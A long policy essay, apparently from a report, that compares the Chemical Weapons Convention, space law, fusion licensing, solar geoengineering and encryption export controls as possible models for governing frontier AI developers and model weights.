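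Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules according to their danger and their commercial use. Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical report to a national authority, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making the most dangerous chemicals there. The OPCW carried out 200 of these inspections in 39 countries in 2025.

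| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close relatives with very few peaceful uses, such as sarin and ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals, some of which could switch to making listed ones | 130 |

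Nearly two-thirds of the visits went to plants that made nothing on the schedules. A commercial plant that can switch products quickly may matter more than one that openly makes a listed chemical, so inspectors look at what the equipment could make as well as what it is making. This is the closest parallel in arms control to inspecting a data centre that could train either a harmless model or a dangerous one, although chemical production, unlike training a model, leaves physical residues that inspectors can sample.

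Companies accept OPCW inspections partly because the organisation protects their secrets. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy head described the confidentiality rules as essential to such intrusive checks. The treaty limits what inspectors may record, and a company can negotiate over access to sensitive areas. Nearly three decades of visits to commercial plants suggest that fear of industrial espionage does not rule out inspection. An AI developer has more to fear, since a single copied file of model weights could be worth more than any chemical recipe.

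### How much inspection there is

The OPCW has few inspectors for the size of the chemical industry. Several thousand plants are open to routine inspection, so at 200 visits a year most can expect to go many years between visits. The OPCW's target is 241 a year, but it cut the number during the Covid-19 pandemic and plans 210 for 2026 and the full 241 for 2027. Its director-general warned in March that rising travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

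Funding also limits the OPCW. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that late payments by member states forced the organisation to use up its whole cash reserve in October 2025, and that the reserve lasts about five weeks even when full.

National law is incomplete too. The treaty requires each member to make its ban binding on people and companies, but only 131 of the 193 members have comprehensive laws to do this. The other 62 have partial laws or none, so their governments have accepted responsibility for their chemical companies without having full legal power to control them. The same weakness let Khan's suppliers operate in Malaysia.

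National police have to deal with secret private production, because the OPCW routinely inspects only declared plants. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in its own buildings and released it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, routine inspectors would have had no reason to visit, because the cult was unlikely to have declared its laboratory. Aum had trained chemists and a great deal of money, yet its sarin was impure and it released the gas crudely, which probably saved many lives. The difficulty of the work protected the public more than any rule did, and a capable AI model might weaken that protection.

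In 2025, the OPCW's director-general described a similar danger in chemistry, saying that new technology lets people make fentanyl and other dangerous opioids faster, more easily and more cheaply, and that this threatens the verification system.

### Syria and the inspection nobody has requested

The best-documented failure involved a government rather than a private firm. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after sarin rockets killed, by some counts, more than 1,400 people near Damascus. It declared 26 sites, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the declared stock. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. They listed 26 issues, of which they had resolved only seven by March 2026.

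The inspectors could show that Syria's accounts were wrong, but for more than ten years they could not find what was missing, and Russia used its Security Council veto to shield Syria from punishment. Better evidence came only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then confirmed that the government had deliberately hidden important parts of its programme. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports more than 100 further suspected sites.

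Even with a cooperative government, the search for Syria's chemical weapons has been difficult. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard for destruction. In May the OPCW found a large undeclared stock of chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed this progress and the restoration of Syria's suspended membership rights.

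The treaty has a stronger tool for cases like Syria's, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government has ever requested one. A government that did might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return.

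OPCW staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative, so governments tend to choose milder steps. In 2025, after reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, Chad, Benin and Mauritania formally asked Sudan for an explanation. More than a year later, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* still called on Sudan to complete its own inquiry.

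In the same statement, Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty and accuses it of two poisonings with Novichok nerve agents and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Laboratories working for the OPCW have confirmed that samples Ukraine collected on the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. The treaty allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare. This ban by purpose covers such misuse, but the inspections do not, because governments do not have to let inspectors check their stocks of CS.

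None of these cases involves a declared commercial plant. This is encouraging for the regulation of private industry, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because inspectors rarely visit each plant and most chemical companies did not want to make weapons anyway.

### Which features AI shares

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that controlling a scarce input helps but is not essential. Governments brought thousands of private plants under a common ban even though they could not track the quantities of most ingredients. They succeeded because chemical companies can be profitable without making what the treaty forbids. A paint maker has no use for sarin, just as a power company has no use for bomb-grade uranium. To comply, these companies complete some paperwork and receive an occasional inspection.

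AI developers are often in a different position, because the ability that worries governments may be the one that customers pay for. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a thief break in. A ban based on purpose would cover the thief, whose attack is already a crime, but the developer could truthfully claim a peaceful purpose. Dangerous biology is closer to the chemical case. Few customers need a model's help with lethal viruses, so a developer can refuse that help to most people without losing much business.

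The chemical treaty combines a broad ban with a list that can be changed, which is probably a more useful model for an AI law than a single compute threshold. Inspectors can use the list to decide where to look, and the ban still applies when the list is out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who take both the nuclear and chemical regimes as models, suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the compute threshold.

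Revising a control list can be slow when many governments have to agree. Novichok agents were not on the chemical schedules when someone used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Members agreed in November 2019 to add them, the first additions to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Open-weight AI models have recently caught up with the leading models in four to ten months, so an AI control list that took 27 months to revise would be several generations of models behind.

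Frontier AI would be easier to inspect than the chemical industry because it has fewer sites. If 40 data centres in the world were large enough to train a leading model, inspectors could visit each one five times a year with the 200 annual visits that the OPCW makes to chemical plants. They could also stay permanently, as the NRC's inspectors do at nuclear plants, which would be impossible across the chemical industry. Inspecting large data centres works only while training a dangerous model requires one.

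Companies in both older industries also got something in return for accepting control. The 1957 Act gave reactor owners insurance they could not buy, and the chemical treaty made it easier for manufacturers to trade with other member countries. Belfield suggests that access to chips could be a similar incentive for AI developers. It would appeal most to companies that cannot already get enough chips, and less to the American companies that lead the field.

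The largest difference between nuclear technology and AI is how much a thief still has to build after the theft. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan then had to build an industry around them, which gave other governments years to notice and tighten their export rules. A thief who copies the weights of a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

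## Whether public rules survived private rockets, fusion and climate intervention

One of A. Q. Khan's suppliers made centrifuge parts in Malaysia, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had no comprehensive law to stop such exports. Space law is meant to close this kind of gap. A government that has joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 must supervise its companies in space and answer to other governments for what they do there. No equivalent treaty covers fusion companies, but they build large machines in fixed places, where a government can license them. Companies that want to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight aren't covered by such a treaty either, and they don't need a federal licence in the United States.

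### A treaty that allowed for private companies

In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space. That July NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that the telephone company AT&T had built and paid for, and the United States would not accept a ban on private operators. As a compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty allowed companies to operate in space if a government took responsibility for them.

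Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, as published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether an agency or a company carries them out. A company's activities also "require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government cannot meet its duty by issuing a permit and then ignoring the satellite.

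Article VII of the treaty makes states liable for damage, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out how. A claim goes to the launching state, meaning any state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and the victim's government can demand the full amount from any of them. The claimant must prove fault if the object hits another satellite, but not if it causes damage on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight.

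Canada has brought the only formal claim under the Liability Convention. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Nobody has tested the convention on a private company's satellite, but the rule would be simple to apply. Pieces of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, fell in Poland in February 2025 without injuring anyone. If they had injured someone, Poland could have claimed from the United States without suing SpaceX or showing what went wrong.

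### From the treaty to the company

The treaty binds governments, so each needs a law that binds its companies. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) explains how Congress divided regulation among agencies. The Department of Transportation, through the FAA, licenses launches and re-entries. The Department of Commerce licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns radio frequencies and sets rules on orbital debris.

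Congress also passed part of the liability on to the companies. To get a launch licence, a company must insure against the damage it might plausibly do to outsiders, up to $500 million. The government has promised to cover roughly the next $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, if Congress votes the money. Congress set up a similar arrangement for nuclear reactors in 1957.

The FAA's strongest power is to refuse the next launch. The first full test of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, wrecked the launch pad and scattered debris, and the rocket did not fly again for seven months while SpaceX made the changes the FAA required. The FAA's fines are small. In 2024 it proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 for breaking licence conditions on two launches, less than 1 per cent of the price of a single launch.

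A company can sometimes get round its own government by launching from another country. The FCC refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because it feared that tracking stations would be unable to track them. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The FCC found out, and the company paid a $900,000 fine. State responsibility worked in the sense that one government recognised the company as its own and punished it. But it did not prevent the launch, and a fine could not have brought the satellites back if they had been dangerous.

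### How SpaceX made rockets cheaper

In 2010 and 2011 NASA used its standard cost model, based on more than 130 earlier projects, to estimate what Falcon 9 should have cost to develop. A NASA market study published by the FAA gives the first results, and NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the revised ones. Under a cost-plus contract the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract the supplier bears any overrun.

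| Estimate | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | NASA's usual methods, cost-plus | $3,977 million |
| First | More commercial methods, cost-plus | $1,695 million |
| Revised | Cost-plus | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed price | $443 million |
| SpaceX's actual spending | – | About $300 million, or $390 million with its earlier rocket, Falcon 1 |

In the first comparison, SpaceX appears to have done the work for a tenth of what NASA would have paid. Part of that gap came from input errors that NASA's staff discovered after visiting the company. They had counted the weight of some structures as electronics and underestimated how many existing parts SpaceX used. The revised fixed-price estimate is only 14 per cent above $390 million, but NASA produced it after seeing how SpaceX worked, so it is hardly a prediction. About half of the $939 million difference between the two revised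 estimates is fees, support and contingency money that the fixed-price version leaves out.

A real saving remains after these corrections. SpaceX attributed it to a small workforce, limited infrastructure and making its own parts, since it estimated that every dollar of subcontracted work ended up costing $3 to $5. NASA's model gave the most weight to the absence of government oversight, meaning oversight by a customer that checks designs and changes its requirements. SpaceX still needed a safety licence, but the government gave up one way of controlling rocket builders to make rockets cheaper, and became more dependent on its licensing power.

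Launch prices fell as well:

price per kilogram = price of a launch ÷ payload

The space shuttle cost about $1.5 billion a flight, averaged over the whole programme, and could lift about 27,500 kg, which works out to about $54,500 per kilogram. In 2025 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million. The rocket lifts about 17,500 kg when its booster returns for reuse, which works out to about $4,000 per kilogram. The shuttle also carried astronauts, so the comparison favours Falcon 9, but not by enough to explain a more than thirteenfold difference.

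Cheaper launches did not produce many launch companies. The US share of the world's commercial launches rose from zero in 2011 to 66 per cent in 2017, partly because of SpaceX, according to NEXTOR (2019), an American aviation research group. By 2025 SpaceX alone carried out about half of all orbital launches, including government launches, and owned roughly two-thirds of working satellites.

Having one dominant launch company makes supervision easier for the United States to organise but harder to enforce, because grounding the company would also ground the government's own astronauts and military satellites. In June 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to carry crews to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

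### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's army after the Russian invasion of February 2022. That autumn, Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to extend the service to Russian-occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war.

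Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States was responsible for Starlink, but no American licence covered this decision. The FAA had licensed the rockets and the FCC the radio frequencies, and neither had any reason to decide where a company should sell internet access during a war. Refusing a customer does not break the treaty, and the Liability Convention does not cover that kind of harm. Ukraine could complain to Washington, but it had no right to the service.

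In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets. An attack on SpaceX's satellites would have been an attack on American property, so its managers' decisions could have pulled the United States into the war.

The US government got more influence over Starlink by paying for it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to supply the service to Ukraine. A contract can specify where the service works and who may switch it off, which no treaty or licence had done. But the supplier has to agree to those terms, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic.

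### Who may photograph a war

The United States has more legal control over satellite photographs. A company needs a licence to operate an imaging satellite. Under that licence, the government can order the company to stop taking or distributing pictures of a particular area, a power known as shutter control. The government has generally preferred quieter methods. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite.

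In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the government asked satellite companies to voluntarily withhold images of the region. Planet Labs, one of the largest, told its customers it would do so until the conflict ended. A voluntary request works quickly and avoids a court case, but it leaves customers with no published order to challenge. The early agreement under which OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 had much the same effect.

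This control weakens when foreign companies can take equally good pictures. A 1996 law forbids American companies to sell images of Israel sharper than those on sale elsewhere. For years the limit was two metres of ground per pixel. In 2020 the government reduced it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling more detailed images. The Commerce Department's licensing rules, adopted that year, apply the same principle worldwide. They place few conditions on a satellite if customers could get comparable images from a foreign company.

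The 2020 rules for satellite images reflect the limits of a national licence, and a licence for AI models could include a similar test. When the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic showed that a Chinese model could be made to do the same thing. Under the satellite rules, regulators would have taken that into account from the start.

### Missions that no agency licenses

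Companies now plan to repair satellites in orbit, remove debris, store fuel and run private space stations. No American agency is clearly responsible for approving these missions, although Article VI requires government approval. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* (2026) notes that the United States has no unified system for authorising and supervising private activity in space.

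Congress asked for a plan in 2015. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the Obama administration chose the Department of Transportation as the regulator, congressional Republicans preferred Commerce, and a bill to give Commerce that role nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent its own proposal in 2023, just before a House committee was due to consider a different one, and neither became law. After more than a decade, there was still no agreement on which agency should be the regulator, although everyone agreed that the treaty required one.

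The Trump administration has gone ahead without Congress. Under its proposed Space Commerce Certification, a company describes its mission to the Commerce Department, which consults the Pentagon, the State Department, NASA, the FAA and the FCC, and issues a certificate if they all agree. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised a "presumption of approval". Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) reports that a trial opened on 20 August, with applications due by 5 October. The trial is voluntary, and its certificates have no direct legal effect.

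A voluntary certificate is a strange way to meet a treaty obligation, since the government is still responsible for companies that operate in space without applying. It may also be open to challenge in court. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) points out an inconsistency in the proposal. The Commerce Department skipped the public consultation that new regulations need on the grounds that companies can always use the existing licences instead. But it also says that the scheme is for activities those licences do not cover. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certificate, which was meant to reduce uncertainty for companies, may add to it.

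The European Union is writing a single compulsory space law, the EU Space Act. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version by 72 votes to one on 19 November 2026, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). That version lightens the requirements for small companies and would treat some applications as approved if the authority missed its deadline. ISS Tracker's *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there* reports that officials had hoped for a first vote by the summer, adoption in 2027 and rules in effect around the end of the decade. That timetable has probably slipped.

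The Act would also require foreign companies that sell satellite data in Europe to follow European rules on debris, unless the EU accepts their home country's rules as equivalent. On the day of the committee vote, about a dozen American officials were in Brussels to argue against this requirement, according to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026). They objected that American law places no such requirement on Europe's Arianespace. The committee would let the EU recognize a country's rules for only four years, with one extra year, and only if that country opens its own market to European companies.

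The United States will find it hard to persuade Europe that the two systems are equivalent if it has no compulsory system of its own for new kinds of mission. This gives the American industry a commercial reason to want a real licence, somewhat as trade with treaty members gave chemical companies a reason to want the Chemical Weapons Convention.

AI may soon test the same gap. UNN reported on 25 November that the Trump administration had approved Musk's plan to put data centres in space. As worded, Article VI would make the United States responsible for an AI model running in one of them and require it to supervise the model continuously, a duty it does not have for the same model running in Texas.

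### Lighter rules for fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones as today's reactors do. The largest fusion project, ITER in southern France, belongs to governments. The European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India signed the agreement to build it in 2006, when they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start the machine in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. In 2024, ITER's managers proposed beginning research in 2034 and first running the machine on its full-power fuel in 2039.

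Private companies hope to finish sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2018, had raised nearly $3 billion by August 2025 and planned to start its test machine, SPARC, in 2027. The two projects' costs are not directly comparable, because ITER is a far larger machine and its members divide the manufacturing among themselves for political reasons. The companies also built on public research. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power* notes that until recently most American fusion research was done in or for the Department of Energy.

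In 2009 the NRC decided that it had authority over commercial fusion but that it was too early to write rules. By January 2023 its staff had three options, according to Mondaq's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Unanimously Votes To Separate Fusion Energy Regulation* (2023). The NRC could license fusion machines under its reactor rules, or under the lighter rules for particle accelerators and medical equipment that also produce radioactive material. The third option, which the staff recommended, was to write criteria that would put more hazardous machines under the reactor rules and the rest under the lighter ones. In April the commissioners voted unanimously to put all fusion machines under the lighter rules, as the industry and its lawyers had asked.

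The physics supports much of that choice. A fusion machine contains no uranium or plutonium and has no chain reaction. If something goes wrong, the reaction stops, so there is no risk of a meltdown, according to Foley Hoag's *Fusion Update* (2026). The main hazards are radioactive parts and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. NS Energy reports that a commercial plant should hold less than 100 grams of tritium.

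The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026. A company would have to describe its machine, its radiation safety and emergency procedures, its staff training and how it tracks radioactive material. It could choose its own design as long as it kept radiation doses below the limits. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines* notes that some developers hope to produce net power in the mid-to-late 2020s, so the rule might be ready just before the machines are. In August the NRC was still working on the final version.

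American states are already licensing fusion companies. Forty states have agreements with the NRC that let them license radioactive materials, and they oversee about 90 per cent of such licences, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Tennessee adopted its own fusion rules on 9 June. In September it gave Type One Energy a commercial licence (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). New Mexico approved a radioactive materials licence for Pacific Fusion in November (Proctor, *New Mexico Agency Backs Pacific Fusion Radioactive Materials License*, 2026).

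Responsibility for a fusion plant is easy to assign because the plant stays where its owner builds it. An accident would mostly affect people nearby, and the authority that issued the licence can close the plant. Weapons are the exception, because tritium increases the power of nuclear bombs and an owner who put ordinary uranium inside a fusion machine could turn some of it into plutonium. The NRC has kept its authority over national security even in states that issue their own licences, so state regulators do not have to deal with that danger alone.

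When the commissioners rejected the mixed system, they also gave up an automatic way to tighten the rules if a later design proved more dangerous. Foley Hoag describes the risk as low for "near-term machines". The commissioners' choice carries a modest risk for fusion, because new designs take years to build and the NRC would know about them in advance. The same choice would be much riskier for AI, because a developer can add a dangerous ability within months.

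### Private plans to reflect sunlight

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. People could do this deliberately. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment essay collection, that average temperatures could begin to fall within months. The effect on regional rainfall is much less certain. To keep the planet cool, somebody would have to go on releasing particles for decades, probably from a fleet of high-altitude aircraft.

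Two companies have entered solar geoengineering, a field previously limited to universities and non-profit groups. Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is designing its own particles and the equipment to spread and monitor them, and expects to sell to governments. Make Sunsets, a small Californian company, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had enough cash for 13 months.

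The United States does not require a federal licence for attempts to cool the climate by reflecting sunlight. *GOP lawmakers question federal oversight of sunlight-blocking tech* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the only legal requirement is to send a one-page form to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The form comes from a 1972 law on weather modification, which mostly means cloud seeding to produce rain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that no other federal agency has a statutory duty in this area. The Invading Sea reported that only four of the 1,084 reports in NOAA's public database in February 2025 concerned reflecting sunlight.

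Local authorities have sometimes acted when federal ones did not. Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening experiment, although the University of Washington had reportedly sent NOAA the required notices. According to the House Science Committee, city officials said the researchers had not told the public the experiment's full scope. Tennessee, which has welcomed private fusion, has banned climate intervention altogether, as has Florida. But wind would still carry particles released over a neighbouring state into Tennessee.

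International law is just as limited. Article VI requires governments to continuously supervise companies' activities in outer space, such as a satellite 500 km up, but it does not apply to reflective particles released 20 km up, because the stratosphere lies well below outer space. Governments have agreed under the UN biodiversity convention not to allow large-scale climate intervention, but IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) notes that this agreement does not explicitly cover small commercial research. The United States never ratified the convention. Lazard's collection lists two proposed resolutions on reflecting sunlight at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed.

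For now, the companies' own promises take the place of many of the missing public rules. In late 2025 Stardust planned to fly aircraft to 18 km, draw in air and test particles inside the plane without releasing them, according to SRM360. By April 2026 its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said there would be no field tests until rules existed, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026). Yedvab has also promised not to deploy the technology without governments' approval. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reported that the company had published 14 pages of safety guidelines but had not yet revealed what its particles were made of.

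The two companies' choice of customer has so far explained their behaviour better than any law. Stardust, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares to a defence contractor, hopes to sell only to governments, so it has a commercial reason to show restraint and avoid annoying them. Make Sunsets sells to individuals and had no such reason to wait. In 2022 it released balloons in Mexico without permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

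If a government did hire Stardust, it is not obvious who would be responsible for the results. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters outside Tel Aviv, while the aircraft might fly from a third country and be paid for by a fourth. Space law would make several of these states jointly liable. But a farmer whose crops failed would also have to show that the particles caused the drought. That would be much harder than tracing a piece of rocket in a Polish field because, according to Lazard's collection, natural variation makes regional effects very hard to predict.

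A company's financial trouble could also endanger the public, because if the cooling stopped suddenly after many years, the warming it had hidden would return quickly. A government could not safely leave the work to a company with 13 months of cash and would have to be ready to take over. The state would then have a duty to keep the system running as well as to pay for damage.

More than 250 researchers, funders and advocates remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment at a closed meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Governments could still agree on rules before anyone cools the planet, because a start-up's balloons would be too small to do it and a large enough programme would need aircraft that satellites and radar can detect.

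### Writing state responsibility for AI

Article VI has worked best for rocket launches. A launch happens at a known site after months of preparation, and an official can stop it. After launch, other countries can track the object and look up which state registered it. The company also wants to launch again, so it has a reason to obey. The system is weaker when these advantages are missing, as when Swarm used another country's rocket and when SpaceX made a decision about service that no licence covered.

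A treaty could make each state responsible for the AI models its companies train or release, and require it to authorise and supervise them. This would cover the law-abiding developers that the main ban in Resolution 1540 leaves out. A model that stays on its developer's computers suits this rule fairly well. The developer can change or withdraw the model while people are using it, so the developer's government could supervise it continuously, as Article VI requires for satellites.

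Liability would be harder to agree on. Space law makes a state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless, and governments accepted that partly because they expected few accidents and could insure against most of them. A single AI model might contribute to thousands of thefts and frauds in a hundred countries. Few governments would promise to pay for all of them, though some might accept liability up to a fixed sum, or only for the worst kinds of harm. Proof would also be a problem, because a criminal could use several models from different countries and leave no sign of which one contributed.

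A treaty would also have to name the decisions that need a government's consent. Starlink shows why, since the United States was responsible for the satellites but had not reserved any say over where the service worked. For AI, these decisions might include cutting off a foreign army's access or giving one country's security services a model that others cannot have. Companies would dislike the consent requirement, and so would customers who chose a private supplier to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing.

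The treaty would achieve little without national laws to enforce it. American politicians have failed for eleven years to decide who should approve a satellite repair mission, while AI developers release new models every few months. The treaty could set a deadline for each member to have a working licensing authority, and let other members refuse models from that member's companies until it has one. The EU Space Act would put similar pressure on foreign satellite operators, and the American reaction to it suggests how much resistance such a rule would meet.

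Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can supervise them after release, and a user in another country may have altered the model before it did any harm. A state could still be held responsible for allowing the release. It might have to show other governments what tests it had required, and pay for part of the damage if it had required none. That would give officials a reason to examine a model before release, when they could still block it.

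## Whether controls on software, computers and genetic material held

American officials tried to stop software from spreading long before anyone published an AI model's weights. Until 2000 they restricted exports of strong encryption, which makes a message unreadable without the key. They also limited exports of fast computers, and since 2010 they have asked companies that make DNA to order to check their orders and customers. These goods are harder to control than enriched uranium because people can copy code, computers get cheaper every year, and dangerous DNA looks the same as harmless DNA until somebody reads its sequence.

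### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Hardly anyone outside government used encryption before the 1970s. Vermeer describes three developments that changed this: the Pentagon needed better protection against Soviet spying, businesses began sending valuable data between computers, and academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key.

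The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing the ability to read them. It unsuccessfully asked the foundation to stop funding the research. It then warned the organisers of an engineering symposium that their meeting would break the rules on arms exports. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried talking openly with the universities, and they agreed to let it review research papers within limits.

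For most of the next two decades, the government classed strong encryption as a munition. A company could not sell it abroad without passing a security review. In practice, passing meant using a short key or keeping a spare key that the authorities could use to decrypt messages (key escrow).

### How the export rules failed

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had also printed the code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and readers abroad could scan it into a computer.

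In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Few people wanted a telephone whose calls the police could decrypt, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the police access and keep the encryption. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

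Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). A district court agreed in 1996. In 1999 an appeals panel also agreed, but only for source code, which people write and read, not for the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, so the panel's decision is not a binding precedent.

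Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights. If they are right, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would have a better chance in court than the encryption rules did. But winning in court would not have helped the government recover the copies of PGP already in circulation.

By the mid-1990s the export rules were also hurting American business, because foreign companies could sell encryption to the banks, hospitals and online shops that needed it. A National Academies report concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption use outweighed the disadvantages. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a technical review. It also let programmers post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

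Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the determined users whom the NSA most wanted to monitor could still get it. The controls also left weaknesses that long outlasted the rules. Companies had built "export-grade" modes with short keys into their products, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force modern web connections to use these modes. Vermeer links the same practice to a flaw discovered in 2023 in radios used by emergency services.

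### The machine that broke DES

The official US cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), dated from 1977 and used a key of 56 binary digits, or bits. Anyone can break such a cipher by trying every key, if they have a fast enough machine:

time to try every key = 2^(bits in the key) ÷ keys tried per second

In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, estimated that a machine able to break the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher, in a day would cost $20 million. Twenty years later, American officials still said that reading one message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, set out to prove them wrong.

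In July 1998 the EFF's machine, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days. The EFF machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key after searching about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky. The table shows how long a full search would take at that speed.

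| Key length | Typical use in the 1990s | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software for export | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | Strong encryption | About 10²⁰ years |

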